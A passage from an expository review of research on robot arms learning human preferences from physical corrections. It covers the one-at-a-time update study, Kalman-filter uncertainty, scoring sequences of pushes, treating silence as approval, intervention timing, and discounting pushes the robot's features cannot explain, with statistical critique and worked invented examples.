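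Each participant worked under four conditions, one for each combination of the two learning rules and two tasks. In both tasks, the arm took a cup from the participant and put it down on the table. In the first, the arm carried the cup too high, so the participant had to correct only the table weight. In the second, it also held the cup at the wrong angle, so the participant had to correct the cup weight as well. The researchers balanced the order of the conditions across participants.

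Participants first practised on a task in which only the cup's tilt needed correcting. Before each task, the researchers showed them the arm's original path and the path they should teach it. They also told participants which features the robot knew about, which rule it was using and how the two rules differed, so that participants would not have to work out the rule during the task. Having to do so could have made the two rules harder to compare.

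The researchers used 14 measures of performance, in four groups:

- **What the robot had learned by the end.** They multiplied each true weight by the corresponding learned weight and added up the results (the dot product), so a higher number suggests a closer match. They also worked out which path the robot would plan with its final weights, and measured its *regret*, the true reward lost compared with the best path. Two further measures compared the height and tilt counts of this path with the ideal ones.
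- **How it got there.** They averaged the dot product over the task, counted how often each of the two weights moved in the wrong direction, and measured how far each one travelled in total. A weight that wanders off and has to come back travels further than one that goes straight to its target.
- **What the arm did.** They measured the regret, height error and tilt error of the path the arm actually followed.
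- **What it cost the person.** They added up the force the person applied and the time they spent pushing.

The main results were:

| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and tilt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights, dot product | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better (p < 0.0001) |
| Regret of the final planned path | One-at-a-time no better | One-at-a-time better |
| Final height error | One-at-a-time **worse** (p < 0.001) | One-at-a-time better (p < 0.0001) |
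| Final tilt error | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |
| Distance the weights travelled | Shorter with one-at-a-time (p < 0.0001) | Shorter, but not significantly |
| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

When both weights were wrong, the robot that updated one feature at a time learned a better objective by every final measure. When only the table weight was wrong, it protected the cup weight, which was already correct, but did worse at correcting the table weight.

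Across both tasks, the update rule affected the final dot product (F(1,81) = 29.86, p < 0.0001), but the size of the effect depended on the task (F(1,81) = 13.07, p < 0.01). Updating one feature at a time led to lower final tilt error in both tasks (F(1,81) = 11.30, p < 0.01). It also led to fewer updates in the wrong direction for both the cup weight (F(1,81) = 44.91, p < 0.0001) and the table weight (F(1,81) = 22.02, p < 0.0001).

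### Which of these results mean the most?

Some of the measures favor the one-at-a-time rule almost automatically, because it makes fewer updates. Suppose someone pushes for 20 time steps so clumsily that each feature has an even chance of changing in the wrong direction. The all-at-once robot updates both weights 20 times and gets each one wrong about 10 times. A robot that chose one of the two features at random each time would update each weight about 10 times and get it wrong about 5 times, even though its choice ignored which feature the person meant to correct. Losey and colleagues report the number of wrong updates, but the share of updates that were wrong would be a fairer measure.

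The same applies to the distance the weights travelled, since for any given push the one-at-a-time robot changes its weights by less in total. It also applies to the cup weight in the first task, which started out right, so a robot that never changed it would have got a perfect score.

The dot product has a different weakness. It can rise just because the learned weights are larger, even if they are wrong. If the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), a robot that learns them exactly scores 0.50, while one that learns (0.9, 0.3) scores 0.60. Scaling the weights to the same overall size first would fix this, but the researchers don't mention doing so.

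The most convincing evidence therefore comes from the paths the robot would plan with its final weights. When height and tilt were both wrong, the robot that updated one feature at a time planned a path closer to the ideal in both. Changing the weights less can't produce that result, because both weights had to change.

The rule's effect on the arm's motion during the task is less clear. On average over the two tasks, the rule made no significant difference to the regret of the path the arm followed. Its effect differed between the tasks, but Losey and colleagues give no breakdown. This is also a blunt measure for comparing learning rules, because it covers the early part of the task, before the robot has learned much, and because a person holding the arm can keep it in the right place whatever objective the robot has learned. The final weights matter more for the next time the robot does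 the task, when perhaps nobody is holding the arm.

The simulation's main finding was that people would need to correct the robot less, but the study found no difference in force or time. This is its biggest departure from the simulation. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest reduction, but there was no sign of one as large as in the simulation, about a third, which would have been a major practical argument for the rule.

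### What participants noticed

After each condition, participants rated ten statements on a seven-point scale. Four statements were about whether the robot had changed its understanding of the right aspects of the task, and participants rated the one-at-a-time robot higher on these (F(1,33) = 5.09, p = 0.031). Three were about undoing corrections, such as having to re-teach the robot something it had known at the start. Participants reported less undoing with the one-at-a-time robot (F(1,33) = 10.35, p < 0.01).

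But they did not feel more successful at teaching the robot, or find it easier to undo its mistakes. The second result makes sense, because a correction meant to undo a mistake is as imprecise as any other push.

The researchers made five comparisons in the survey, so one of them could easily look significant by chance. A common safeguard is to divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.01. The result for undoing meets this stricter threshold, but the result for correct updates doesn't.

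Participants also knew which rule the robot was using, and having just heard that it would change only one thing per push may have made them more likely to believe that it understood them. The ratings for undoing agree with the counts of wrong updates, but allowing only one change per push automatically lowers those counts to some extent, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems.

People had less to undo but spent no less time pushing. They may have used the time they saved to correct the features separately. Another possible explanation is that the length of the task limits how long anyone can push. People can't make corrections after the arm has put the cup down, so a robot that learns slowly ends up with worse weights instead of taking up more of the person's time.

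### Why might one wrong weight be harder than two?

The study found the clearest benefit from changing one weight at a time in the second task. The reasoning about single pushes in the previous section suggests that it should instead help most when the other weights are already right, as they were in the first task and in the simulation. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule becomes more useful as the teaching gets more complex, and say it is not yet clear whether it is better for simple tasks. That describes the results but doesn't explain them. The explanations below are untested conjecture.

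In the first task, the one-at-a-time robot may have missed the small pushes people use for fine adjustment. A firm push changes the cup's height more than its tilt, so the robot picks the right feature. But as the cup gets close to the right height, the person presses more gently while their hand may wobble as much as before. In the following invented example, the table weight needs to rise by 0.50 and the cup weight should stay where it is:

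| Push | Change in height count | Accidental change in tilt count | One-at-a-time robot updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.10 | Table weight |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.08 | Table weight |
| Third, a light touch | 0.05 | 0.06 | Cup weight |

With a learning rate of 1, the all-at-once robot gets the table weight exactly right but moves the cup weight by 0.24. The one-at-a-time robot leaves the table weight 0.05 short and moves the cup weight by only 0.06. The study found the same pattern, with the one-at-a-time robot doing better on tilt and worse on height.

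The all-at-once robot may also have received more corrections to its table weight. If participants had to keep pushing to undo an accidental tilt, each push also changed that weight and gave them another chance to get the height right. However, the time people spent pushing did not differ significantly between the rules, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

Another possible explanation is that the features were poorly scaled, which could make the robot pick tilt too often. But poor scaling would also have held back the weight on the table feature in the second task, where the one-at-a-time robot did better on height.

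For the second task, the direction of the accidental changes may be what matters. In another invented example, both weights need to rise by 0.50, but pressing the cup down tips it further, and levelling it lifts it again. Pressing down changes the counts for "low" and "level" by (0.25, −0.10), and levelling changes them by (−0.10, 0.25). After two pushes of each kind, the one-at-a-time robot has reached (0.50, 0.50), while the all-at-once robot is only at (0.30, 0.30) because each correction has partly cancelled the other. If the accidental changes helped instead, the all-at-once robot would learn faster.

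The learning curves fit this account. In the second task, the all-at-once robot's weights temporarily became less like the true ones before recovering. Losey and colleagues interpret this as participants accidentally teaching the robot something wrong and then having to undo it. The one-at-a-time robot's weights matched the true ones more consistently.

### How far the study can be trusted

Twelve people are a small sample, and nearly all of them had technical training. They may have found it easier than most people would to think of a robot's behavior as a list of separate features.

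The analysis also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The F statistics have 81 degrees of freedom, which is what 96 runs would give, or eight per person, so participants probably did each condition twice. The researchers allowed for some people being better teachers than others overall. But with only twelve people, 81 degrees of freedom implies that they did not allow for the rule helping some people more than others. A stricter analysis would treat the study as twelve comparisons, one per person. The largest effects would probably remain significant, but some of the smaller ones might not.

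As in their first study, the researchers chose the objectives and showed participants the ideal path. But someone correcting a robot at home has no ideal path to copy, and may only notice that the cup is too high once it is moving. They may also change their mind halfway through, which would count as an error in an experiment with a fixed target.

A more serious limitation is that participants knew how each rule worked. The researchers did not tell them to correct one aspect at a time, but knowing that the robot would respond only to the largest change gave them a good reason to. If they did, part of the benefit in the second task came from people making cleaner pushes rather than from the robot interpreting messy ones. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed another group who didn't know which rule was running.

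The only task with one wrong weight was about height, and no task had only tilt wrong, so the mixed result might come from something particular to height, such as how this arm moves when someone presses it down. Only two weights needed teaching, so the study provides little evidence about a robot with ten features.

The researchers also didn't compare the one-at-a-time robot with an all-at-once robot that had a lower learning rate. Such a robot would also change its weights less with each push, so some of the benefit of one-at-a-time learning might come from smaller updates in general. The final paths in the second task suggest otherwise, since a robot that made smaller updates would have had trouble moving both weights far enough.

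### Later comparisons

This study was the first test of the one-at-a-time rule with people. It appeared in both the 2018 conference paper and the later journal paper, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. According to the conference abstract, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI reproduces, people teaching one feature at a time perform better, "especially in tasks that require changing multiple features". The journal paper is less positive and reports more openly that the rule made learning about height worse in the task with one wrong weight.

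As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the comparison with new participants. Researchers still cite the result. For instance, Ngui and colleagues credit the rule with reducing unintended learning. But they compare their own method only with FERL, which learns new features from movements that people demonstrate, and they have not yet run a user study.

Other researchers have also compared their methods with alternatives to the one-at-a-time rule. Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), tested their method against FERL and coactive learning, which uses the same update as the all-at-once rule. Wang and Fitzgerald compared theirs with an adapted version of MILE, which learns from both when and how people intervene. These comparisons were reasonable for the questions they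 were asking, but they add no evidence about the one-at-a-time rule beyond what was available in 2018.

The exception is Mehta and colleagues' work on StROL, which adds a correction to the robot's learning rule and trains that correction in advance on simulated people who push imprecisely. They included the one-at-a-time rule in both their simulations and their user study. Two of the four researchers, Bajcsy and Losey, had helped develop the one-at-a-time rule, so this wasn't an independent test.

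In one simulation, 100 simulated people taught a robot arm whether to reach for or avoid a cup and a plate. Each person corrected the arm for the first five time steps, with varying amounts of noise and bias. In the other simulation, a robot car had to work out whether each of 250 simulated drivers behind it wanted to change lanes. Both simulations also included the all-at-once rule, but every statistical test that Mehta and colleagues describe compares StROL with one of the other rules, so none directly tests which of the two older rules copes better with imprecise people.

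When the simulated people wanted things that StROL's training had not prepared it for, its results with the arm did not differ significantly from those of the all-at-once rule (p = 0.40) or the one-at-a-time rule (p = 0.30). This indirectly suggests, but doesn't prove, that the two older rules performed about equally there, since they could differ slightly from StROL in opposite directions. The simulation code is public, in VT-Collab's *StROL RAL*, so a direct comparison would not take much work.

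In the user study, twelve people from the Virginia Tech community taught a seven-joint Franka arm to carry a cup across a table with a plate and a pitcher on it. One of the three tasks had three features, as in the original study, and the other two had four. Each participant used StROL, the one-at-a-time rule, and a rule that ignores pushes that don't match any feature the robot knows. The study didn't test the all-at-once rule, so it can't count as a replication.

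StROL led to lower regret than either of the others, and people spent less time correcting the robot (p < 0.05 for each comparison). However, StROL's training had included the preferences that participants had to teach in two of the three tasks. The one-at-a-time robot had no such information, so this comparison doesn't show whether picking a single feature helps.

Some people using the one-at-a-time rule spent a long time correcting the robot and still ended up with high regret, and others gave up after a few corrections. Both also happened with the rule that ignores unexplained pushes. In the original study, participants had one or two weights to correct and knew how the robot would interpret their corrections. Mehta and colleagues do not mention explaining the rules to their participants. If the rules weren't explained, some people may have kept trying to fix several things with one push,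 without knowing that the robot would learn about only one of them.

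## What can a robot conclude from few pushes, or from none?

Someone using a robot arm at home may push it only once during a task. If they press the mug down, the robot gets good evidence about height, some misleading evidence about any other features the push happened to change, and no evidence about the rest. But the all-at-once and one-at-a-time rules store only a single number for each weight, so the robot cannot distinguish a weight that twenty pushes have confirmed from one that the designer guessed or one that a single slip has changed.

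A few pushes are not enough for random errors to average out. The robot can also become too sure about features that nobody meant to correct, and it can take the long stretches without a push as approval of everything it did.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

The Kalman filter that Losey and O'Malley proposed in 2018 records the robot's uncertainty about the weights in a covariance matrix, P. Each diagonal entry of P is the variance of one weight, which is high when the robot is unsure of that weight. The other entries record whether errors in two weights are correlated.

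The filter makes two assumptions about the person. Their true weights stay the same from one correction to the next, apart from a small random drift with covariance M, which allows for people who don't know exactly what they want. The feature counts of their corrected path are those of their ideal path plus random error, with covariance N. After each push, the robot calculates

K = (P + M)Hᵀ[H(P + M)Hᵀ + N]⁻¹

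θ′ = θ + K(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

P′ = (I − KH)(P + M)

I is the identity matrix, and H again holds the J_i, the responses of the feature counts to each weight. The gain K replaces the learning rate. It makes the robot learn quickly about a weight it is unsure of, and slowly if it is already sure of the weight or expects noisy corrections.

In an invented example, a robot carrying coffee has one weight for passing over a laptop and another for passing over a table. Both weights start with a variance of 1, each count has a noise variance of 0.25, and there is no drift. The planned path runs close to the laptop, so changing the laptop weight by one unit would change the laptop count by 1. The table is farther from the path, so the same change in the table weight would change the table count by only 0.1.

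| Feature | Response of the path (H) | Gain (K) | Variance before the push | Variance after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Table | 0.1 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.96 |

After one push, the robot is much more certain about the laptop but almost as uncertain about the table as before. This is reasonable, because the push was so far from the table that a person's opinion about the table would hardly have affected it.

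However, the formula for P′ doesn't contain the push. If the path ran close to both objects, both entries of H would be 1, and any push would reduce both variances to 0.20. A push meant only for the laptop that accidentally moved the arm away from the table too would therefore leave the robot confident in a false preference about the table. In Losey and O'Malley's laptop example, the robot stays unsure about the table. With two features, equal noise and equal starting uncertainty, the equations produce this result only if the path responds more strongly to the laptop weight than to the table weight.

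So the filter prevents overconfidence about a feature when a push could not have given information about it, but not when the push changed the feature by accident. A designer who knows which features people tend to disturb by accident could set higher noise for them in N, and the robot would learn about them more slowly and remain less sure.

### Asking questions and acting cautiously

Because P′ doesn't depend on the push, the robot can work out in advance how much it would learn from a correction in a given situation. Losey and O'Malley have it choose the starting position, or the arrangement of objects, that would leave the least overall uncertainty. The robot starts between the laptop and the table if it is equally unsure about both, and nearer the table if it is less sure about the table. The robot would learn nothing if the laptop were far from the path, since a small correction there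 would leave the laptop count unchanged. A robot can move laptops in a simulator, but in someone's kitchen it can usually choose only where to start.

When nobody is available to correct it, the robot can plan for unfavourable weights. For k features, it lists 2k + 1 candidate sets of weights: its best estimate, and variations one standard deviation above and below it in k directions. Ideally, it would choose the path whose worst reward across the candidates is highest. That calculation is hard for a real arm, so Losey and O'Malley use a shortcut. The robot finds the best reward it could achieve under each candidate, then plans for the candidate where this is lowest. If the table weight is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the robot plans as if crossing the table were bad.

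But which behavior the robot treats as cautious depends on how the designer defined the feature. Feature counts are never negative here, so an unsure robot assumes a low weight and avoids whatever the feature measures. It keeps away from the person if the feature is closeness to them, but brings the coffee closer if the feature is distance from them. Measuring each count relative to that of an ordinary path would remove this dependence.

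Losey and O'Malley tested the learning part with simulated people, using 48 arrangements of the starting position, laptop and table. At each step, the simulated person picked the waypoint furthest from where they wanted it and moved it closer. The true weights were +1 and −1, and the robot started with both at 0. The researchers compared the filter with the all-at-once update, setting that update's learning rate to the filter's average gain so that neither method took larger steps overall. The filter's weights approached the true ones faster, and its paths lost less reward.

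In another test, one weight started at 0.9, close to its true value of 1, and the other started at 0, though its true value was −1. Choosing its own arrangements helped the robot most here, because it could concentrate on the second weight. But the researchers had also given the first weight a starting variance of 0.01 in the filter, which marked it as reliable, and the all-at-once update cannot use such information.

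Losey and O'Malley describe the simulated corrections as biased because the simulated people fixed only one waypoint at a time. Each correction always moved that waypoint towards the path the person wanted. The simulation, which involved no real people, therefore tested incomplete corrections but not the accidental pull that could make a robot confident in a false preference about the table.

### Reading several pushes together

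With the filter, the robot still interprets each push separately, which can go wrong when one push makes sense only together with the next. Li, Canberk and colleagues study such a case in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*. Two robot arms are carrying a full grocery bag to the wrong side of a table. The person can hold only one arm at a time, so they push one arm towards the correct side, which squeezes the bag, and then push the other arm after it, which restores the bag's shape. From the first push alone, the robot could conclude that the person wants to squeeze the bag.

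The robot instead gives the whole sequence a single score. Each push u bends the path left by the previous push, producing the paths ξ₁ to ξₙ. For a candidate set of weights θ, the score is

D(θ) = Σ ρⁿ⁻ⁱ R(ξᵢ; θ) − γ Σ ‖uᵢ‖²

The first sum adds the reward of the path after each push. The discount ρ makes earlier paths count less, so a temporary squeeze matters less than the final result. Earlier paths still count, because people are unlikely to crush the bag just to avoid an extra push. The second sum is the total effort of the pushes, and γ sets its weight.

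The robot then compares this score with D*(θ), the highest score that a person with those weights could have achieved with the same number of pushes. The probability of the sequence is approximately exp(D(θ) − D*(θ)). Unlike the all-at-once update, this comparison accounts for whether a cleaner correction was possible. If every possible first push squeezes the bag, the best achievable score also includes a squeeze, so the robot doesn't treat the squeeze as a sign of what the person wants.

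Suppose, with invented numbers, that each push adds 0.5 to the count for progress towards the right side. Pushing the first arm also adds 0.4 to the count for squeezing, and pushing the second arm subtracts 0.4 from it. Everyone gives progress a weight of +1. Someone who wants the bag to keep its shape gives squeezing a weight of −1, and someone who likes it squeezed gives squeezing +1. All pushes take the same effort, and ρ is 0.5.

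For the person who wants the shape kept, the two pushes score 0.5 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.05, which is the best they could do. For the person who likes squeezing, the same pushes score 1.45, but they could have reached 2.25 by pushing the first arm twice. The robot's conclusions are as follows:

| How the robot reads the pushes | After the first push | After the second push |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, each compared with the path before it | Liking the squeeze is 2.2 times as probable | Both are equally probable |
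| Together, compared with the best possible sequence | Both are equally probable | Keeping the shape is 2.2 times as probable |

Finding the best sequence takes too long while someone is pushing, so Li and colleagues do it beforehand for a short list of candidate weights, by trying random times for the pushes and optimising the forces for each. During the task, the robot only has to score what the person actually did.

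In the first test of the method, 15 people used arrow keys in a web browser to steer simulated robots away from a danger zone and towards the right goal. With one robot, looking only at the final path worked about as well as scoring the sequence, since people could correct nearly everything. With two robots that had to keep formation, the final path was much less informative.

Nine people then corrected two real Franka arms carrying a grocery bag, five times each. The robot had to identify the correct weights from three candidates. Scoring the sequence identified them in 82% of cases, compared with 53% for the final path and 31% for separate pushes. That works out to 37, 24 and 14 correct answers out of 45. Guessing would give about 15, so interpreting the pushes separately was no better than chance, even though people had been told what the arms should do and had seen a good path.

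The researchers chose a task in which a clean correction was impossible, so this method's large advantage is unsurprising. Choosing from three candidates is also much easier than estimating several weights from scratch. And the method needs the person to make the second push. If someone tips the mug while lowering it and never levels it, the tilt remains in the path, and the robot is likely to conclude that they don't mind the tilt.

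### Does silence mean approval?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, argued that a robot can learn even when nobody touches it, because a supervisor who could step in and doesn't also gives feedback. Their method uses both interventions and the lack of them to limit the values a robot can assign to its actions. In driving tests, about a minute of expert control was enough for the robot to learn from scratch to avoid collisions. Jeon and colleagues extend the idea to a person who can choose how to give feedback. If the person switches the robot off instead of correcting it, that choice suggests that a correction would not have been enough.

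*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models how a person decides whether to step in. The person considers how much better their own action would be than what they expect the robot to do, then subtracts the effort of intervening, c. The probability that they step in is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of the result. If c is 1, they step in 16% of the time when they would gain nothing, 50% when they would gain 1, and 84% when they would gain 2. When the person doesn't step in, the robot can therefore conclude only that any fault was probably too small to be worth the effort.

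But the model applies this probability at every time step. At ten steps per second, a full second without a push has a probability of about 18% if the person has nothing to gain by pushing, and about 0.1% if they would gain 1. The robot would conclude that a faultless motion is about 180 times as probable as a faulty one, when the person may not have reacted yet. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, people typically took two to four seconds to react.

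Korkmaz and Bıyık's method matched or outperformed five alternatives in four simulated tasks. But the simulated supervisors used the method's own formula to decide when to step in, so these tests couldn't show what happens when people hesitate.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, looked at hesitation directly. Human experts supervised simulated cars and took over when necessary. Some reacted too late, and others waited to see whether the car would recover. The researchers then trained cars on the recordings and measured how often each one crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side:

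| How the method treats silence | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Takes it as approval (Spencer and colleagues) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Allows for delay (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

On the highway, taking silence as approval was worse than ignoring it, and every run ended early. On the roundabout and at the intersection, it may have helped slightly, but the differences were within about the normal variation in the results. So silence isn't always misleading, but taking it as approval can do a lot of damage when people react late.

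Zhu and colleagues' own method asks the expert to rate each intervention afterwards, from 1 for reacting to a minor mistake to 4 for being too late to prevent a crash. If even a tolerant or distracted expert took over, the driving was probably worse than driving that a stricter expert left alone. The method uses such comparisons to learn how bad each action is. When the researchers replaced the experts' ratings with rougher ones, the failure rate on the highway rose from 0.34 to 0.58. Someone correcting a robot arm at home could give similar ratings, but might not bother. (These cars learned how to drive directly, rather than learning weights for a list of features.)

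People may also be judging the robot's recent progress rather than its current action. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, in 24 runs. Compared with the best available actions, the robot's actions were about as good when people stepped in as when they didn't. The difference was that progress had stalled or reversed over the steps before an intervention. On this account, people who don't step in think the robot is still making progress, which it could be doing while carrying the mug too high the whole way.

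A model built on stalled progress ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with people did. The researchers had tuned the model on data from people and had only eight participants, but the finding agrees with what other supervisors report. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), one participant said they waited 10 to 20 seconds when a mobile robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. If the robot interpreted that wait as approval, it would learn that being stuck is acceptable.

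Wang and colleagues found that people supervising a block-placing arm missed more necessary corrections in the first half of the session than in the second (p = 0.0095). They argue that a missed correction does more harm than an unnecessary one, because it can teach the robot that a failure was a success, while an unnecessary correction still shows it an acceptable way to do the task. The arm's failures in this study were easy to see, such as a block heading for a hole of the wrong colour. People would probably overlook a slight tilt or a violated preference about the table edge more often.

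Losey and O'Malley's filter could also make this mistake. In their setup, the simulated person corrects the robot every time. If a designer also ran the update after tasks in which nobody pushed, the weights would stay the same, because the planned and corrected paths would be identical. But the variances would shrink just as they do after a real push. In the laptop example, one task without a push would reduce the variance from 1 to 0.20. A safer robot would treat the absence of a push as very noisy evidence, and only about features whose faults the person could have noticed and had time to correct.

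### What the timing of a push reveals

The timing of a push may give the robot information that the push's direction doesn't. Wang and colleagues later used timing to infer a person's goal, which was where the gripper should put a block. This is a different problem from learning how much someone cares about height or tilt.

For each possible goal, the network trained to predict when people intervene estimates how probable a correction would have been at the moment the person intervened. If the arm is heading straight for the red hole, someone who wants the block there is unlikely to intervene, so if the person does intervene, the true goal is probably somewhere else. A separate model uses the position and velocity of the gripper when the person first grasps it to predict where they will let go. The combined model multiplies the two sets of probabilities, with exponents of 0.8 for timing and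 0.2 for position and velocity.

The researchers compared the models on a grid of possible goals 1 cm apart, over 50 random splits of the data. For corrections in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the robot's path, the combined model inferred the goal more accurately than timing or position alone. When they also included the latest corrections, the combined model did worse than position alone. People making those late corrections grasped the gripper close to the goal, so position was very informative. Timing still had the larger exponent in the combined model, which may be why it did worse. A robot could reduce that exponent as it nears the end of its path.

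Timing also didn't help once the robot knew where the person had let go. The researchers had hoped timing would show more precisely how far off a block could be and still drop into the hole, but people usually released the gripper so close to the right place that there was little left to learn.

Wang and Fitzgerald used corrections from the same 120 people to learn a value function, which scores each moment of a motion by how good it seems to the person. They kept only corrections made in the first 90% of the path, so that there was enough motion before and after each one. This left 876 of the roughly 3,600 corrections in the earlier analysis, so about three-quarters of the corrections seem to have come in the last tenth of the path, where timing was least useful.

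They built pairs of moments from each correction, in which one moment should score higher. After the intervention, the corrected path should score higher than the planned one. For the moments before the intervention, they tried assuming either that the robot's behaviour seemed worse with every step or that it improved to a peak and then got worse.

They tested the value functions on inferring the goal and on predicting how many seconds remained before the person would intervene. Mismatch with the true goal is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions agree:

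| Source of the pairs | Goal mismatch, weighted sum | Goal mismatch, neural network | Error in predicting the intervention, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| After: corrected path better on average | 1.704 | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| After: corrected path better at each matching point | 1.574 | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Before: steadily worse | 2.095 | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Before: better, then worse | 2.570 | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

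The motion after an intervention was best for inferring the goal, and the motion before it was best for predicting the intervention. Wang and Fitzgerald then trained one value function on each and used them together. The combination did well on both tasks, though not significantly better than the best single method on either. It outperformed their adaptation of Korkmaz and Bıyık's method on both (p < 0.001), and it worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in its training data.

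A weighted sum of features did much worse than a neural network at inferring goals. This doesn't show that weighted sums are wrong for the mug example, because the features here described the motion itself, such as whether the arm was heading straight for a possible goal. The training also used the true goal of each trial, which a robot in someone's home wouldn't know. Every path in the data ended in a correction, so the test measured how well the robot could predict *when* someone would intervene. It didn't measure how well the robot could predict whether they would intervene at all, so it provides no evidence about how to interpret the absence of a correction.

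The assumption that behaviour gets steadily worse may also suit this experiment better than everyday use. In failed trials, the robot had planned to go to the wrong place from the start. In everyday use, an arm might carry a mug correctly for most of its path and go wrong only when it reaches a laptop. A robot that assumed a steady decline would learn to devalue the correct part too. Wang and colleagues had warned in the earlier supervision study that the motion before a correction isn't always informative, particularly with a robot that often fails.

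People's delays in responding limit how precisely the timing of a correction can identify its cause. If the arm moves at 10 cm per second and the person takes two to four seconds to respond, the arm has travelled 20 to 40 cm since the fault began and may now be passing something else. People also stepped in earlier or later depending on how competent the robot had seemed, so the same delay can mean different things.

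Still, timing might help a robot choose which feature a push was meant to change. If the mug began to tilt three seconds before the push and its height had been constant for much longer, tilt is the more likely target, even if the push changes height more. Neither timing study tested this. The robot would have to look back over several seconds, and someone who had put up with the wrong height until then could still mislead it.

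## How can a robot discount a push it cannot explain, or withstand a noisy one?

Suppose the robot has a feature for the mug's height but none for its tilt. The mug is tipping, so a person twists the gripper to level it, which also lowers the arm a little. The all-at-once and one-at-a-time rules both learn a preference about height, the latter because it has no other feature to choose. A robot with a Kalman filter would also become more confident in this mistaken preference.

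*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a robot should learn less from a push that its known features explain badly. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to demonstrations. Both papers report the same experiments with pushes, so those experiments count as one piece of evidence.

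### The smallest push that would have done the same

Most methods fix the noisily rational model's coefficient β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it from the person's behaviour and use that estimate as the robot's confidence.

Ideally, the robot would keep a probability for every combination of weights and β. If no set of weights explained a push, the probability would move to low values of β, at which all pushes are about equally likely, and the robot's beliefs about the weights would hardly change. Bobu and colleagues do this for full demonstrations, which the robot can analyse afterwards, using a grid of 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. They give every set of weights the same overall size, because doubling the weights and halving β would leave the probabilities unchanged.

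This takes too long while someone is pushing, so for pushes they add an assumption. The person first decides what feature counts the path should have, then looks for the push that achieves them with the least effort. All the pushes that lead to the same feature counts also earn the same reward, so the reward cancels out and only the effort matters. Laplace's method then gives, for a push u,

P(u | Φ(ξ_h), β) ≈ C β^(k/2) exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

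Here u* is the smallest push that would have produced the same feature counts, k is the number of directions in which a person can push, λ is the penalty on effort, and C doesn't depend on β. The value of β that makes the observed push most probable is

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

In an invented example, the robot knows only about height, a push is a force in three directions (k = 3), and λ is 1:

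| Push | Squared effort | Smallest squared effort for the same change in height | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units down, 1 sideways | 10 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 down, 2.8 sideways | 10 | 2 | 0.19 |

Both pushes take the same effort, but most of the second one didn't change the mug's height. Someone who wanted the mug lower could have lowered it just as far with much less effort, so they probably wanted something else. For simple features like this one, the difference in squared effort between the actual push and the easiest alternative is the squared size of the part of the push that the feature doesn't account for.

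The unexplained part of a push grows with the force of the whole push. If the person gives the first push twice as hard in the same direction, β falls from 1.5 to 0.38. If they give the second push half as hard, β rises from 0.19 to 0.75. The robot would then trust a gentle push that goes mostly sideways more than a firm one that goes mostly down. Since people vary their force for reasons such as alarm, a designer might do better to divide the unexplained effort by the total effort, though Bobu and colleagues do not test this.

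### Confidence for each feature separately

Suppose the robot also has a feature for closeness to the person, and the person presses 3 units down while pulling 1 unit towards their body. The smallest push that changes both features by these amounts is the push itself. The difference in effort is therefore zero, so β is infinite and the robot would confidently learn both preferences.

To avoid this, Bobu and colleagues estimate β separately for each feature, because users "tend to accidentally correct more than one". The smallest push that would produce the same change in height is 3 units down, which gives a β of 1.5. For closeness, the smallest push is 1 unit towards the body, which leaves a squared effort of 9 and gives a β of only 0.17. The robot therefore learns mainly about height.

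This works like a gradual version of the one-at-a-time rule, with the added option of rejecting every feature. It also shares some of that rule's weaknesses, as three invented pushes show:

| Push | What the person meant | β for height | β for closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 down, 1 towards the body | Lower | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| 1 down, 1.2 towards the body | Lower | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2.2 down, 2.2 towards the body | Lower and closer | 0.30 | 0.30 |

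In the second row, the slip is larger than the intended movement, so the robot has more confidence in the wrong feature. In the third, the person meant both changes and made them perfectly, but each feature on its own explains only half of the squared effort. The robot therefore has little confidence in either and may learn almost nothing from a good correction.

### From confidence to a smaller update

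The robot still has to decide how low β must be before it stops learning. Bobu and colleagues define a variable E, which is 1 if the known features explain the push and 0 if they don't. They collected pushes whose purpose they knew, calculated β for each, and fitted two curves per feature, one for explained pushes and one for unexplained. During a task, the robot initially treats both cases as equally likely, then compares the heights of the two curves at its new estimate of β to get p, the probability that the known features explain the push.

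Bobu and colleagues write the objective as a cost to be minimised. In terms of reward, with ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r), their update is

θ′ = θ + αwΔΦ

w = p exp(θ′ · ΔΦ) / [p exp(θ′ · ΔΦ) + (1 − p)(ν/π)^(k/2) exp(−ν‖ΔΦ‖²)]

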